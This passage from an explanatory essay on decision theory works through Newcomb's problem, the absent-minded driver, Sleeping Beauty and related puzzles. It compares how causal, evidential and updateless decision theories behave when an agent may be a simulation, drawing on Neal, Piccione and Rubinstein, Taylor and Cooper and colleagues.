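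Neal argues that if you learned exactly how these common causes connected your choice to the forecast, you should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the connections are, you should also take both without knowing them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this step. He argues that your choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until you learn the cause, so the two situations are different problems and may have different answers. Neal's argument therefore won't persuade someone who already accepts EDT.

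This reasoning does weaken one common reason for accepting EDT. Many people find one-boxing obvious when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulation could be that accurate, CDT also recommends one-boxing in those cases, so the intuition no longer favours EDT over CDT. This depends on Neal's claim that such accuracy requires a simulation, which is plausible for people but not for every algorithm, since a predictor can forecast a simple program perfectly by reading its last line, without simulating it.

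### Three simulations and eight cents

A predictor that can't simulate someone perfectly might run three simulations and go by the majority. Suppose that each run, real or simulated, independently takes one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations then take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real person receives on average

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

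Neal finds that the best p is about 0.99983, which yields $1,000,000.08. At that value, each run takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, so the real person gains about 17 cents on average from the extra $1,000. Two of the simulations take both boxes in the same game only about once in 12 million times, which costs about 8 cents on average and leaves a profit of about 8 cents.

You would settle on the same p from inside one of the runs. You are the real person with probability ¼ and one of the simulations with probability ¾. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from taking one box is therefore

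¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at p = 0.99983, so you have no reason to regret whichever choice your randomising gives you. Neal concludes that we shouldn't treat the real person and the simulations as one person making one choice, because they do better when they can choose differently.

### The absent-minded driver

The number of runs in Neal's examples is the same for every policy. The number depends on the policy in a problem that *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced to game theory. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike and he won't remember whether he has already passed one,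 so his only input is "at an exit".

Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by continuing with some probability p each time. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so his algorithm runs 1 + p times on average. The plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted that plan and arrives at an exit. If he made the trip many times, a fraction 1/(1 + p) of the exits he came to would be first exits. At p = 2/3 he therefore believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first exit. A CDT agent considers changing only what it does now, and assumes that it will follow the plan at any other exit:

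Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. For any other p, the gain from continuing rather than exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the rate at which the plan's value rises with p, and the denominator is the expected number of runs. By CDT's calculation, he therefore gains from continuing more often exactly when doing so would improve the plan.

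The figure of 8/5 exceeds the plan's value of 4/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report a puzzle that Grove and Halpern drew from this difference. In the bar, the driver thinks 4/3 is a fair payment for abandoning the trip. At an exit he refuses it, although he always knew that he would reach one. He refuses because his beliefs at an exit give double weight to trips on which he reaches two exits. These beliefs lead him to the right action here but overstate what the trip is worth.

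The agreement with the best plan also depends on his treating the other exit as outside his control. If he could instead choose a new p for this exit and any later one, while still believing with probability 3/5 that this is the first, he would lower p from 2/3 to 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry insisted that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein considered this assumption possible but not compelling. They asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event rather than as evidence of what he will do at the next exit, when he will be in identical circumstances. CDT and EDT disagree on the same question in the prisoner's dilemma between copies.

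### Matching the beliefs to the decision theory

Philosophers disagree about how to form self-locating beliefs, and usually argue about it using the example of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it falls heads and twice if it falls tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. *Thirders* hold that each time she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of wakings follow heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she was certain to wake and has learned nothing about the coin. The driver's 3/5 comes from the thirders' method, which counts the expected number of runs in each situation. Several authors call this method the self-indication assumption (SIA).

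Cooper and colleagues show how the dispute enters Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and does as the simulation indicates. There is one run on heads and there are two on tails, as with Beauty's wakings. A thirder believes with probability 1/3 that she is the simulation, and a halfer with probability ¼. For a thirder, the gain from one-boxing by CDT is

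1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

The policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000, and two-boxing $251,000. The difference of $499,000 is the thirder's gain times the expected number of runs, 1.5. A halfer who follows CDT also takes one box at these stakes, but partly by luck. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would still be the better policy, worth $750,000 against $650,000. The thirder would still take one box, but the halfer would take both because ¼ × $1,000,000 is less than ¾ × $400,000.

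With EDT, halving works instead. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study both pairings, CDT with a general form of thirding and EDT with a general form of halving. An EDT agent treats its choice as settling what it does in every run with the same input, so its evaluation in each run already includes the policy's full effect. Thirding would count that effect again for every additional run. Halving divides the probability of each course of events among the runs in it, so the agent recovers the policy's original value when it adds the shares together.

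Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that exploits a halfer who considers each bet separately. In Beauty's terms, somebody offers her a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 if the coin fell heads and loses $1 if it fell tails. Such a halfer accepts every time, so she gains $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails, an average loss of 45 cents. A halfer who follows EDT realises that accepting once means accepting at every waking, and declines.

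### The general results and their conditions

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) proves a general version of the driver's result. In a memoryless environment, the agent's output depends only on its current observation. The proof assumes that the agent knows how the environment works and that the expected number of runs is finite. Newcomb's problem, with either kind of box, and counterfactual mugging fit these conditions if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

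Here, CDT *permits* a policy if an agent that expects all its other runs to follow the policy cannot do better by departing from it in this one. In Taylor's setting, CDT with thirding permits every ex ante optimal policy. To see why, suppose a policy is changed by shifting a little probability from one output to another on some input. This changes the policy's value by the sum of the gains in all the runs that receive that input, each weighted by how often it is expected to occur. Thirding uses the same weights. If switching outputs were a gain according to CDT, this shift would therefore raise the policy's value, and the policy could not have been optimal.

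In a comment on the post, Oesterheld gave a matching argument for EDT with halving, assuming that a choice is evidence only about runs with the same input. He noted that Conitzer had found a case where the result fails if the agent also treats runs with different inputs as linked. Another commenter thought that dividing the probabilities and then adding them back together achieved nothing. Oesterheld agreed that this was mathematically pointless and said its only purpose was to give EDT the self-locating beliefs people usually expect it to have.

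Taylor's theorem covers copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends to predictors, twins and others whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. Their main setting has a single input and lets the agent randomise. They start from a result of Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) for exact copies, which says that CDT with thirding permits a policy if and only if no small shift towards any action would increase its value. They then prove the following for other kinds of dependence:

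| How the other party's behaviour depends on the agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|
| The other party could produce it by sampling the agent's action a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the samples | CDT with thirding over these simulations permits every ex ante optimal policy |
| It varies smoothly, so that it has a derivative at every policy | CDT with a more general kind of self-locating belief permits every ex ante optimal policy |
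| It varies continuously | Policies that CDT permits in closer and closer approximations converge on the ex ante optimal ones |
| It jumps | In some cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT permit an ex ante optimal policy |

Even Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem has a jump, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anybody who randomises. No fixed number of samples can distinguish someone who always takes one box from someone who does so 99.9999% of the time. Cooper and colleagues also need the random choices in different runs to be independent once the policies are fixed, and they show that they cannot drop this condition.

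These results don't reach cases like Drescher's agent-simulates-predictor problem, where the difficulty is what the agent has calculated. Taylor leaves that extension open.

### Permitted policies that are worse

Because CDT evaluates changes to one run at a time, it can permit policies that are far from the best. Suppose we change the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for continuing past both. Always continuing is best. But if he expects always to exit, he concludes that he is at the first exit. Continuing would take him to the second, where he would exit and get 0, so CDT permits him to exit now and get 1. UDT1 avoids this mistake, and it does so without comparing whole policies, which UDT1.1 does. Both exits give the algorithm the same input, and UDT1 evaluates each possible output as the output of every run with that input.

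A permitted policy can even be the worst one available. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Dorothea, who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

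Theodora would behave in this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated runs and one real one, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT with these beliefs permits three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
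| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The last is the best of all her policies, and the middle one is the worst. At 0.36, she would do better with either a higher or a lower probability, but changing the action in only one run brings no gain.

Neal's three simulations have the same weakness. If you expect every other run to take both boxes, the other two simulations will outvote you, so taking one box gains nothing if you are simulated and costs $1,000 if you are real. CDT then permits everyone to take both boxes and leave with $1,000 instead of $1 million.

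In Bomb, MacAskill's predictor also worked by simulation, so an agent that sees a bomb may be the simulation. This argument assumes that the simulation saw a bomb too, and it ignores anything the simulation might feel. If the agent expects to take Left, real agents almost never see a bomb, so an agent that does see one is almost certainly the simulation. If the simulation took Right, the predictor would plant a real bomb and the real agent would take Left and burn, so CDT permits taking Left. If the agent expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, and the agent is the real one with probability of about one half. Taking Left would then save $100 in either case but bring an even chance of burning to death, so CDT also permits taking Right, as long as the agent counts burning as a loss of more than $200. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply,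 because the agent doesn't know what each option will lead to. The agent's beliefs about whether it is the simulation depend on what it expects to do, so CDT permits whichever choice the agent expects to make.

An updateless agent does not have this difficulty, because it compares the policies directly. One can add a rule to CDT for selecting the best of the permitted policies, but the agent would have to judge which is best from a viewpoint before the problem began, and the simulation argument was meant to avoid relying on that viewpoint.

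### A losing bet with two simulations

Careless counting of simulations can make a losing bet look profitable. Suppose Omega asks for $101 if the coin falls tails. If it falls heads, Omega gives $100 to those who would have paid, and it runs two simulations to find out. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $101 = −$0.50. But of the three equally likely runs that receive the request, two are simulations. It is tempting to reason that paying is worth

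2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

Someone who reasons like this will keep playing and lose an average of 50 cents a round. The calculation combines EDT with thirding, and it counts the single $100 prize twice. Someone who combines EDT with halving gives heads and tails equal weight and refuses to play.

For CDT with thirding, the answer depends on how Omega uses the simulations. If Omega picks one at random and ignores the other, each has only half a chance of affecting the prize. Paying is then worth 2/3 × ½ × $100 − 1/3 × $101, a loss of about 33 cents, so a CDT agent refuses. If Omega requires both simulations to pay, each one's payment is decisive as long as the other pays. An agent that expects to pay therefore values paying at $33, and CDT permits it. CDT also permits refusing, because one simulation cannot win the prize alone. An agent with correct beliefs and correct causal reasoning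 can therefore accept a bet that it should have declined.

### Predictors that don't simulate

If the agent knows that the predictor infers its choice without simulating it, the agent has no reason to think it is a simulation, so under CDT it takes both boxes again. The updateless answer stays the same. If what matters is how the forecast depends on the choice, it seems odd for the agent's answer to depend on whether the predictor ran the program or analysed it.

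To get round this, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves. You might then treat a prediction that is certain to match your choice as a copy of yourself, even though the predictor never simulated you. This would bring CDT back to one-boxing, but it changes what the belief is about. Someone who thinks she may be a simulation can be right or wrong about it, whereas it's much harder to say what would make it true that she is a line in a proof.

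Cooper and colleagues note that whenever three simulations can reproduce an agent's behaviour, four can as well, because a rule can ignore the fourth. Adding idle simulations raises the agent's probability of being simulated but doesn't change which policies CDT permits. This is another sign that such probabilities can work well as a method of calculation even when no fact about the world fixes them.

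An agent that is merely unsure of the predictor's method is in a better position, though Neal sets this case aside. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation with probability s, and otherwise uses a method that the agent's choice doesn't affect. There are then s simulated runs on average for every real run, so CDT with thirding takes one box when s × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. This is true whenever s is above 0.001, so a small suspicion of being the simulation is enough. An agent with that suspicion might also suspect that the whole episode is simulated and no real person or money exists, a possibility Neal mentions but doesn't pursue.

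The number of simulations may also be unclear. Neal asks whether two computers that run the same artificial mind in identical surroundings contain two conscious beings or one. If they contain two, he asks whether a single computer that performs each operation twice, to catch errors, also contains two. A thirder's probabilities depend on the answer, but the value of a policy does not, since the real agent receives the same payoff however we count.

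### Simulations that care only about themselves

If the simulation cares only about its own fate, its choice makes no difference to it, because it presumably stops existing soon after choosing and the money goes to somebody else. In that case you should choose as though you were real, and CDT takes both boxes.

Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and you can never be sure which of them you are. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent. Who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about the present "me" would have no reason to care about their own future either. Others attach more importance to continuity. Someone who would refuse to die in exchange for a perfect simulation of themselves can reasonably deny that they share the simulation's interests.

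However, the argument works even if the simulation cares only a little about the real person. If it values a dollar for the real person at w dollars for itself, CDT takes one box when ½ × w × $1,000,000 exceeds ½ × $1,000, which is true for any w above 0.001. In counterfactual mugging, where the prize is only a hundred times the payment, w must exceed 0.01.

UDT relies on a similar assumption. Its utility function ranks whole histories, so a simulated run chooses the output that leads to the best history, no matter who receives the money. Neal has to argue that a simulation would care about the real person, whereas UDT builds that concern into the utility function.
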